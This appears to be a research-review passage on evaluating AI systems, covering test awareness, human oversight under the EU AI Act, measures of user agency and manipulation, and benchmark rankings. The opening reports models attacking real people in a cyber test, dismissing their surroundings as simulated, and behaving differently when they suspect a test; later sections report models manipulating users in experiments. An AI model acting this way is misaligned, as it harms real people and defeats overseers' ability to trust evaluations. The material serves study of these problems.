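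In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained statements that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. The possibility that its conduct was being tested came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. It came up much more often with newer Anthropic models, which also attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is better conduct and how much is better recognition of tests.

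Suppose a model attacks in 1% of runs overall, but suspects a test in 80% of runs and never attacks in those. Its attack rate in the remaining runs is 0.01/0.20 = 5%. An evaluator could report both rates, although the runs in which the model suspects nothing may differ in other ways too. The estimate also depends on how the evaluator detects suspicion. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test of conduct in its reasoning in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct in 45% of its answers.

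More realistic tests would reduce the problem but can be dangerous. Live internet access made the July test realistic, but it also exposed real people to the model's actions. According to Anthropic, the institute no longer includes live access as standard in its cyber testing. Simulations are safer but give a capable model more chances to notice that something is fake.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. The incident supports this, because the "personas" were real people. In the follow-up experiments, every clearly invalid argument the model made about whether the maintainer was real favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. Good conduct deserves less weight when a model has recognised the test, since users need it to behave just as well when it thinks nobody is checking.

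## Measuring human oversight

Tests before release never find every fault in an AI system, so the EU's AI Act also relies on people to catch mistakes while a high-risk system is in use. An evaluator can easily check that a company has given somebody this job, but it is much harder to find out whether that person catches the mistakes.

### What Article 14 requires

The current text of the rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppose a hospital uses software that labels each emergency patient "urgent" or "not urgent", and a nurse oversees it. The provider must supply the software in a way that enables her to:

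- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on an AI system's output, a tendency called automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse a label;
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

Oversight measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the product or specify measures for the organization using the system, such as a hospital, to carry out. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

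Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's provision on automation bias mandates only awareness of it, and that a nurse who is aware of it may still accept a wrong label at the end of a night shift. They see a considerable risk that providers will just add a warning to the instructions. In their view, the word "effectively" in Article 14 means that providers should also have to check whether such warnings work.

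Providers control some causes of automation bias, such as the interface and instructions, while deployers control others, such as a nurse's workload in a hospital. Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes only providers responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should share the provider's duty.

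The Act also doesn't mention the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may consider rejecting good advice less serious than following bad advice. If so, providers have a reason to encourage overseers to override too often, and some of the resulting harm would fall on patients.

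### When oversight is effective

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a credit score was decisive for the final decision on a loan. If it was, the decision could count as automated even though a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

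*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) came out of a summer 2025 meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields met to work out what effective oversight involves. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this definition, a nurse's training certificate and her button for stopping the system are only means of reducing harm.

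Human oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person must recognise bad outputs, which may look like good ones. In synergy, the person must override wrong outputs and trust right ones, ideally well enough that the two together do better than either alone.

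The framework also helps identify why oversight fails. To monitor the software, the nurse must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority and skill to act, and a practical way to do so in the time available. If she misses a heart attack because the patient's blood pressure is on another screen, more training probably won't help much.

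Some problems can't be detected by looking at one patient at a time. If the software underestimates heart attacks in women, the nurse might notice a few odd labels, but the pattern would appear only in data on hundreds of patients. Gaube and colleagues therefore add two layers to the nurse's real-time oversight. In the systemic layer, people such as developers study results over weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, people such as compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

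Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. These exercises suggest that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but they didn't test whether overseers who follow it catch more mistakes.

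### Measures of reliance

An evaluator who knows which outputs are right and which are wrong can calculate three rates:

correction rate = wrong outputs overridden / all wrong outputs

false override rate = right outputs overridden / all right outputs

joint error rate = (wrong outputs accepted + right outputs overridden) / all outputs

The last formula assumes a yes-or-no decision, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", where overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a right one makes it wrong. If the output is a drug dose, an overseer could replace one wrong dose with another.

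Suppose the hospital's software labels 1,000 patients and gets 100 wrong.

| Overseer | Wrong labels overridden | Right labels overridden | All overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Nurse A | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 (5%) | 105 | 85 |
| Nurse B | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 150 | 130 |
| Nurse C | 10 of 100 | 95 of 900 (11%) | 105 | 185 |

Nurse A misses 40 errors and adds 45, which leaves 85 instead of 100. Nurse B catches just as many wrong labels but spoils twice as many right ones, so the hospital would make fewer errors without her. An overseer reduces errors only if

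correction rate / false override rate > right outputs / wrong outputs

Here the right-hand side is 900/100 = 9, so a nurse who corrects 60% of wrong labels must override fewer than 6.7% of right ones.

This condition gets harder to meet as the software improves. If the software made only 20 errors in 1,000 labels, nurse A would correct 12 of them but wrongly change 49 correct labels, leaving 57 errors instead of 20. A hospital that upgrades its software should therefore not assume its old oversight arrangements still help.

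The evaluator should also compare the joint error rate with the nurse's error rate when she works alone. If nurse A would make 70 errors without the software, the 85 she makes with it are fewer than the software makes by itself but more than she would make alone, and synergy would require fewer than 70.

The override rate, or how often an overseer disagrees with the system, is a poor substitute for these measures. Nurses A and C both override 105 labels, but one improves the results while the other nearly doubles the errors. A very low override rate can still be a sign of rubber-stamping. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes guidance in which European and British data protection authorities warn that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

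Counting errors ignores how serious they are. If nurse B's corrections rescue patients with heart attacks and her mistakes only move people with sprained ankles up the queue, the hospital may be right to keep her despite the 130 errors. None of these rates measures the patient's ability to make informed choices, which is also part of human agency.

For some decisions, nobody can say which outputs are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool that picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, just below the 80% threshold the tool's provider has adopted. An overseer might still reasonably judge the shortlist fair and let it stand, and an evaluator couldn't easily say whether she had missed an error.

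### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation complies with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist with items such as whether the overseer has been made aware of her tendency to overtrust AI, whether her training was adequate and whether there is a stop button. Researchers could instead run an experiment, recording whether overseers who monitor the system for a set time notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

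A checklist is cheap and resembles the audits that companies already undergo. Its main weakness is that oversight can pass it without working. Nurses A and B could have the same training, the same warning about automation bias and the same stop button, and so get identical results. Adding items about skills or maximum shift lengths would help somewhat, but Langer and colleagues point out that such a list could be extended indefinitely. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the checklist.

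A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), shows what a checklist for human oversight might look like. It lists 32 documents that providers and deployers could prepare, 24 of which concern how the system meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and cybersecurity. An organisation could produce all 32 without learning how many mistakes its overseers catch.

The same guide proposes a more informative test. Providers would build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and deployers would use it to see how their staff respond. In AESIA's example, software for an insulin pump proposes an inappropriate dose, and the doctor has to notice and correct it. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, since a planted error in real use could harm a patient. The list of 32 documents includes manuals for this mode but no record of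 how overseers performed.

A forced-error test must also include correct outputs, and the evaluator must count how many of them people override. Otherwise, a doctor who rejected every dose the system recommended would get a perfect score, much as a chatbot can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request. The test may also overstate how many errors people would catch at work if it contains more errors than they normally see, because people will probably pay closer attention when every second case is wrong than when they see one mistake a week.

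Experiments provide direct evidence of effectiveness, but they are expensive. Langer and colleagues say that organisations would need experts in psychology or human-computer interaction to design and interpret them. Results from one hospital may not hold in another, and they may become outdated after a software update or a change of staff.

Measuring oversight also requires many cases. If a nurse wrongly overrides 5 of 100 right labels, the 95% confidence interval for her false override rate runs from about 2% to 11%. That range includes the rates of both nurse A, who helps, and nurse B, who does harm. Even if the evaluator already knew that the nurse corrects exactly 60% of wrong labels, showing that her false override rate is below the 6.7% limit would take about 900 right labels. At one minute per label, that is 15 hours of her time. Testing several nurses together would take less of each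 nurse's time, but the result would be an average that could hide a nurse like B.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but it would miss cases in which the checklist gives a clear but misleading answer. It seems better to decide whether to run an experiment based on how much harm an undetected error could do.

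Records from real use could fill part of the gap. AESIA recommends that systems log the software's proposal and the person's final decision. In an emergency department, doctors often find out within hours how ill a patient was, so the hospital could calculate correction and false override rates without a special experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could also check the times of decisions for signs of inattention. Logs are less useful in hiring, because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

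### What experiments have found

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight prevents discrimination. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game for real money in which they decided how much of a loan to pay back.

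The researchers then trained AI models to predict how applicants would perform. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

In the summer of 2023, researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third got advice from a fair AI and a third got advice from a generic AI. The researchers warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

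Professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic AI, which was discriminatory. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans didn't shrink. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

When the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. An evaluator who measured oversight by how often people disagree with the software would have rated their oversight highly. Yet the AI's bias toward men still affected whom they chose, and a small influence on each decision can produce discrimination across thousands of decisions.

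Gaudeul and colleagues don't report correction or false override rates, but participants' earnings roughly measure joint performance. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those who received AI advice earned no more than those who didn't. The AI's advantage may be exaggerated, because the researchers didn't evaluate the models on a separate set of applicants. The task was also artificial, with small payments and no chance to meet anyone.

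Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should stop relying on individual overseers and adopt an integrated approach that includes continuous monitoring of outcomes. That would correspond to the systemic layer in the Dagstuhl framework.

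Practice and explanations don't necessarily make people better at overseeing an algorithm. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. Kaya and Bogers (2026) find that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions are still scarce.

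In medicine, using AI may also weaken the skills that doctors need to oversee it. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies (bowel examinations) at several clinics in Poland. After the clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so differences between patients or in doctors' workloads could explain some of the drop. If AI use does weaken these skills, a doctor who passes an oversight test might fail it months later.

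### Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green makes a more fundamental criticism of oversight rules in a 2021 paper. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that they all rest on the assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms, and that most research contradicts it.

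According to one account, people who oversee algorithms sometimes trust them too much and sometimes override them wrongly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

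Green's larger objection is that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. When critics say that an algorithm is inaccurate or biased, officials can answer that a human makes the final decision. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, software that scores the risk of reoffending, in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that can't change a sentence, and if the score can change one, the court needed to examine whether it was good enough.

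Oversight rules can also shift blame for an algorithm's errors onto the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible because they chose to introduce the system. He proposes that before using an algorithm, agencies should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval.

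Human oversight does sometimes succeed. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The Parliament Magazine article adds that people have successfully intervened when their self-driving cars were getting into danger. HIIG, a German research institute, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. These examples show that oversight shouldn't be dismissed altogether, but they don't justify assuming that it works in an untested system.

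Another reply is that the AI Act requires human oversight in addition to accuracy, data quality and risk management, so a provider can't lawfully use an overseer to excuse a system that fails those other requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier also want technical standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias. They describe testing each oversight scheme as a possible "gold standard", though they doubt that lawmakers will require anything so costly for every high-risk system. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want such tests to be mandatory. Mandatory tests would answer much of Green's objection if a bad result could stop an organisation from using the system, but they would be another source of false reassurance if the organisation only had to file the result.

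Part of the disagreement is over what "human oversight" means. Green uses the term only for a person's judgement at the moment of an individual decision, whereas the Dagstuhl definition includes the people who monitor, redesign or suspend the whole system. Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. Green allows that better designs might help, such as asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. He remains sceptical because organisations usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, and then ask those staff to check its predictions.

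Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, argue that law and research treat oversight too much as a procedure. They propose exercises in which people reflect alone on an AI system's risks, then listen to each other's concerns and recommendations. They piloted these with a company, a group of researchers and a university class to explore whether the exercises were feasible and useful to participants. The exercises might prepare overseers for questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether a hiring tool's shortlist is fair, but an evaluator would still need to find out whether overseers make better decisions afterwards.

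Green's point about blame holds even when oversight works. Nurse A reduces the hospital's errors, but she still misses 40 wrong labels in every 1,000. The hospital chose the software, set her workload and decided that one nurse was enough, so it shares responsibility for the errors she misses.

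## Measuring whether AI supports its users' agency

A person can have full control over an AI system and still lose agency to it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to accept a job in another city. She can ignore its advice or end the chat. But the chatbot might push her toward an answer with flattery or selective facts. If she consults it about every decision, she might also stop trusting her own judgement. A test of human oversight would miss most of these effects.

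### What agency can mean

Researchers use at least five conceptions of human agency, and most instruments cover only one or two of them.

| Conception | What it requires | How the chatbot could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from manipulation | Nobody bypasses her reasoning | It invents a deadline to rush her |
| Informed choice | She has accurate beliefs and acts on her own values | It wrongly assures her that rents are low |
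| Felt control | She experiences the decision as her own | It makes her feel like a bystander |
| Skill and independence | She can manage without the system | She never learns to negotiate a salary |
| Influence over her circumstances | Her actions can change her situation | It accepts the offer for her, which closes off other options |

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence and leaves the person free to reject it. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. The AI Act bans manipulation only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

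*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Losing a skill counts only if she needs it to form accurate beliefs, make her own value judgements or act on her values. For example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

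*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency more broadly, as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by acting in one's environment. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same case. If a chatbot wrote all the woman's letters exactly as she wanted them, she would not be disempowered in Sharma and colleagues' sense, but she might become less able to write them herself.

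### Questionnaires on autonomy and control

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure how much control users feel they have. Participants use an AI system and rate their agreement with a few statements, and the researcher averages the ratings. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) describes a plan to adapt psychologists' autonomy scales for older people who use AI agents. Possible additions to the scales cover whether users feel able to direct the conversation, adjust the agent's settings and pursue their health goals, and whether they are comfortable with the wider social effects of using the agent.

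In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), the item on perceived control covers only the personal information that people give the agent. A user could feel in control of that information while the agent steers her decisions.

*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) compared three ways of replying to emails: without AI, by writing prompts for an AI system, and by answering questions that the system generated. Participants felt significantly less agency and control when they answered the system's questions than in either other condition. The reported statistics imply that the study had only about 12 participants. The ratings also don't show whether the finished emails said what participants wanted to say.

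How much control people feel also depends on what they know. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with Day, an AI companion that had a goal for each conversation. The researchers revealed these goals in interviews afterwards. A questionnaire completed before the interviews would have measured how much control people felt when they didn't know about the goals. An evaluator could ask the same questions before and after revealing such goals and report both scores.

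### Experiments on persuasion and manipulation

Experiments can reveal effects that people don't notice. For persuasion, researchers usually calculate

persuasive effect = average shift toward the AI's position − average shift in a comparison group

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then either discussed it with the company's Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive anyone in another. Afterwards, participants rated the belief again and decided whether to commit money to their position.

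Akbulut and colleagues found that the model they tested could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. An evaluator who only counts tactics in transcripts therefore can't tell how much influence they had. Measuring only belief change doesn't isolate manipulation, because good arguments also change people's minds. They measure both tactics and belief change, and call the latter "persuasive efficacy" because it can include honest persuasion. Their results varied by topic and country, so a reassuring result about health advice in Britain may not hold for financial advice in India.

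*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested whether people resist manipulation better when they can see it. Participants talked to an agent that was trying to change their beliefs. Their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the agent's goal on a 100-point scale, but only 3.3 points when the interface disclosed the agent's tactics during the conversation. The disclosures had no effect on how confident people were in their final beliefs, so asking about confidence would not have detected the difference. The comparison doesn't show how far an honest argument would have moved participants.

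People may notice manipulation without resisting it, so the protocol for *AI Watchdog* (2026) records separately whether participants flag a suspicious message and how often they choose the option the AI favours.

### Experiments on dependence and skill loss

To find out whether people lose skills, researchers have to take the AI away:

skill effect = unaided score after practice with AI − unaided score after practice without it

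In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved results in maths practice by 48%. On a later exam, which they took without it, those students did 17% worse than students who had practised without AI, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). A version that guided students instead of just giving them answers largely prevented this harm.

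Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect after sessions of about 15 minutes. Adults solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that was removed without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

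That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. They excluded 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues checked people's skill before anyone had access to AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems was not.

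People who said they mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so this difference may partly reflect motivation rather than the type of help they asked for. Payment didn't depend on correct answers, so people lost no money by giving up.

None of this proves that people lose skills permanently. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes this point about both trials and cites another study in which AI helped people immediately with no detectable loss of skill afterwards. To measure dependence properly, researchers would need to retest people after months of ordinary use.

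### HumanAgencyBench and newer tests

Experiments with people are slow, so evaluators also use benchmarks that score a model's behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues chose six behaviours that they think support agency. They used GPT-4.1 to write 500 test messages for each behaviour and to screen the messages for quality.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What scores well | Average score |
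|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | Respecting that value | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | Correcting it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |
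| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Guiding questions and background | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the risks | 33.0% |

Another model, o3, scores each reply by starting from 10 points and subtracting a fixed number for each fault, down to a minimum of zero. For the learning tests, it subtracts 7 points for giving the final answer, 5 for offering a method that requires no thought from the user, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for offering no direction for further learning. A reply that gives the answer therefore can't score more than 3, however good the explanation. One reply by Claude 3 Haiku had all four faults, worth 18 points, and scored zero. The researchers set the weights using their own judgement.

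The 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, had very different strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the results as a ranking or as scores to maximise.

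To check the scoring, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 of the replies. After correcting for chance, agreement between o3, the AI scorer, and their average rating was 0.58. Agreement between one crowdworker and the average of the others was only 0.32. The AI scorer was closer to the average rating than most crowdworkers were, but people disagreed widely about what supports agency. The tests are in English, and each covers only a single reply, so they can't detect dependence that develops over weeks.

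*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It adapted HumanAgencyBench into 40 pass-or-fail criteria and used an AI model to play a persistent user for up to six turns. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 72.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the undesirable ones in only 45.8%. The tests and scoring differ from those in the original benchmark, so these figures don't show whether models have improved since 2025.

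Longer conversations revealed failures that testing a single reply would have missed. When a simulated user asked for help choosing between two jobs, GPT-5.6 Terra began with a balanced comparison. After the user became frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." It later admitted that it had been too certain.

ImpactBench used GPT-5.6 Luna as its scorer. The same model was one of the ten tested and came second overall, behind another OpenAI model. The majority of outside experts agreed with its judgement in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. This is fairly good, but it doesn't rule out a bias toward models that write like the scorer.

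### Disempowerment in real conversations

Because simulated users may behave differently from real ones, Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Anthropic's software used AI models to classify and summarise the conversations, so the researchers did not have to read private chats.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so the study mainly measures "disempowerment potential": signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. After a quick filter had removed irrelevant chats, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each type as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, and confirming a delusion is severe. For actions, asking whether to send a message now is mild, while handing over many decisions across several areas of life is severe.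 Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In these cases, Claude was usually supplying a verdict or script that the user had asked for, rather than manipulating the user.

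Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice never return to the chat to mention it.

The ratings are uncertain. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. The data also come from one company's product, although the researchers published their instructions so that others can repeat the analysis.

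User feedback would have been a misleading measure. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to undermine users' agency received more approval than average. Approval fell below average where people seemed to have acted against their values, but it stayed high where they had adopted false beliefs. Training models to maximise immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse.

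### The Human Agency Scale

At work, researchers often measure agency by how much of a task a person does. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, introduced the Human Agency Scale for this purpose:

- H1: the AI handles the task alone.
- H2: the AI needs minimal human input.
- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
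- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

The Stanford researchers asked 1,500 American workers to rate tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts to rate what was technically feasible. The ratings covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers in 47 of the occupations most often chose equal partnership with AI. Workers chose a higher level of human agency than the experts did for 47.5% of tasks, and the same level for 26.9%.

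The researchers interpret the workers' answers as the level the workers want, but the question was how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker might think a task needs little collaboration and still want to do it herself. The researchers also stress that a higher level isn't inherently better. Someone who supervises a tedious data transfer at H4 may have less say over her working day than someone who hands it to the AI at H1.

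Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later applied the scale to about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They classified 72% as H4, which they describe as a human leading with AI assistance, and 18.2% as H1 or H2. To check their definitions, they had compared human and AI labels on ten conversations for each measure and revised the instructions until the labels matched. Because they revised the instructions using those same conversations, the match is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on new ones.

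These results seem to conflict with the disempowerment study. Only 4.9% of conversations about personal medical guidance were at H1 or H2, compared with 58.7% of those about creating presentations, so by this measure people keep much more agency when they ask about their health. But Sharma and colleagues found healthcare among the topics with the most disempowerment potential, at around 5%. Both could be right, because a patient can direct a conversation by asking questions and still believe false reassurances.

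All these instruments concern people who use AI. They would not record a job applicant's loss of influence over her own career when software rejects her, because she never uses the software herself.

### Users' wishes and their long-term abilities

A design choice can raise one agency score and lower another. Models score higher on HumanAgencyBench when they ask clarifying questions, but participants in the email study felt less agency when they answered an AI system's questions. Felt agency can also rise while a benchmark score falls. Suppose the chatbot divides the woman's job decision into ten small steps and asks her to confirm its recommendation for each. She might feel more in control than if it had given her a single recommendation, even though she accepted its view ten times.

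The hardest conflict arises when a user wants something that may weaken her abilities. In HumanAgencyBench's learning tests, the user asks for guidance without the answer, so a model that gives the answer doesn't follow her request. In an ImpactBench conversation, by contrast, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a finished thesis statement and outline, and the model eventually wrote the whole essay. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues treat this as a failure, although the model would have had to override what the student wanted in order to pass.

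There is a good case for doing what users ask. Adults constantly decide which skills are worth keeping, and someone who wants a document converted may not want to learn how. In the Stanford survey, workers favoured automating 46.1% of tasks even after considering the risk to their jobs, most often to free up time for more valuable work. Sharma and colleagues worry about people ceding their judgement, but they also warn that an AI can disempower users by substituting its own values for theirs, even if the aim is to help them. A model comes close to doing this when it withholds an answer for the user's own good.

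The case for protecting people's long-term abilities is that they may not notice they are losing them. Participants in the fractions experiments did better while they had the assistant, and the loss appeared only after it was removed. Liu and colleagues argue that a good mentor sometimes declines to help, and that AI systems should also consider the long-term effects of their help. Some skills, such as those doctors need to oversee medical software, also protect other people.

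A reasonable default is for the model to do what the user asks, unless that would defeat one of the user's longer-term goals or other people depend on the user having the skill. A student's request for an essay is harder to judge than a request to convert a document, because students have usually enrolled in order to learn. Evaluators could test this by giving a model the same problem from two users, one who wants to learn the method and one who only needs the result. A model that withholds the answer from both imposes its developers' preferences on the second user. If the user hasn't stated a goal, the model can ask whether she wants the answer or help working it out.

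## Whether tests of the same criterion agree

Evaluators who test the same models for bias with different benchmarks may disagree about which model is fairest. Raw scores are hard to compare because one benchmark may report the share of correct answers while another may report a gap between groups, so researchers usually rank the models on each benchmark and check how well the rankings match.

### How to compare rankings

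Suppose an evaluator runs five models on two bias tests and two reasoning tests, with these invented results (1 is the best rank):

| Model | Bias test 1 | Bias test 2 | Reasoning test 1 | Reasoning test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, expresses the match between two rankings as a number:

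ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

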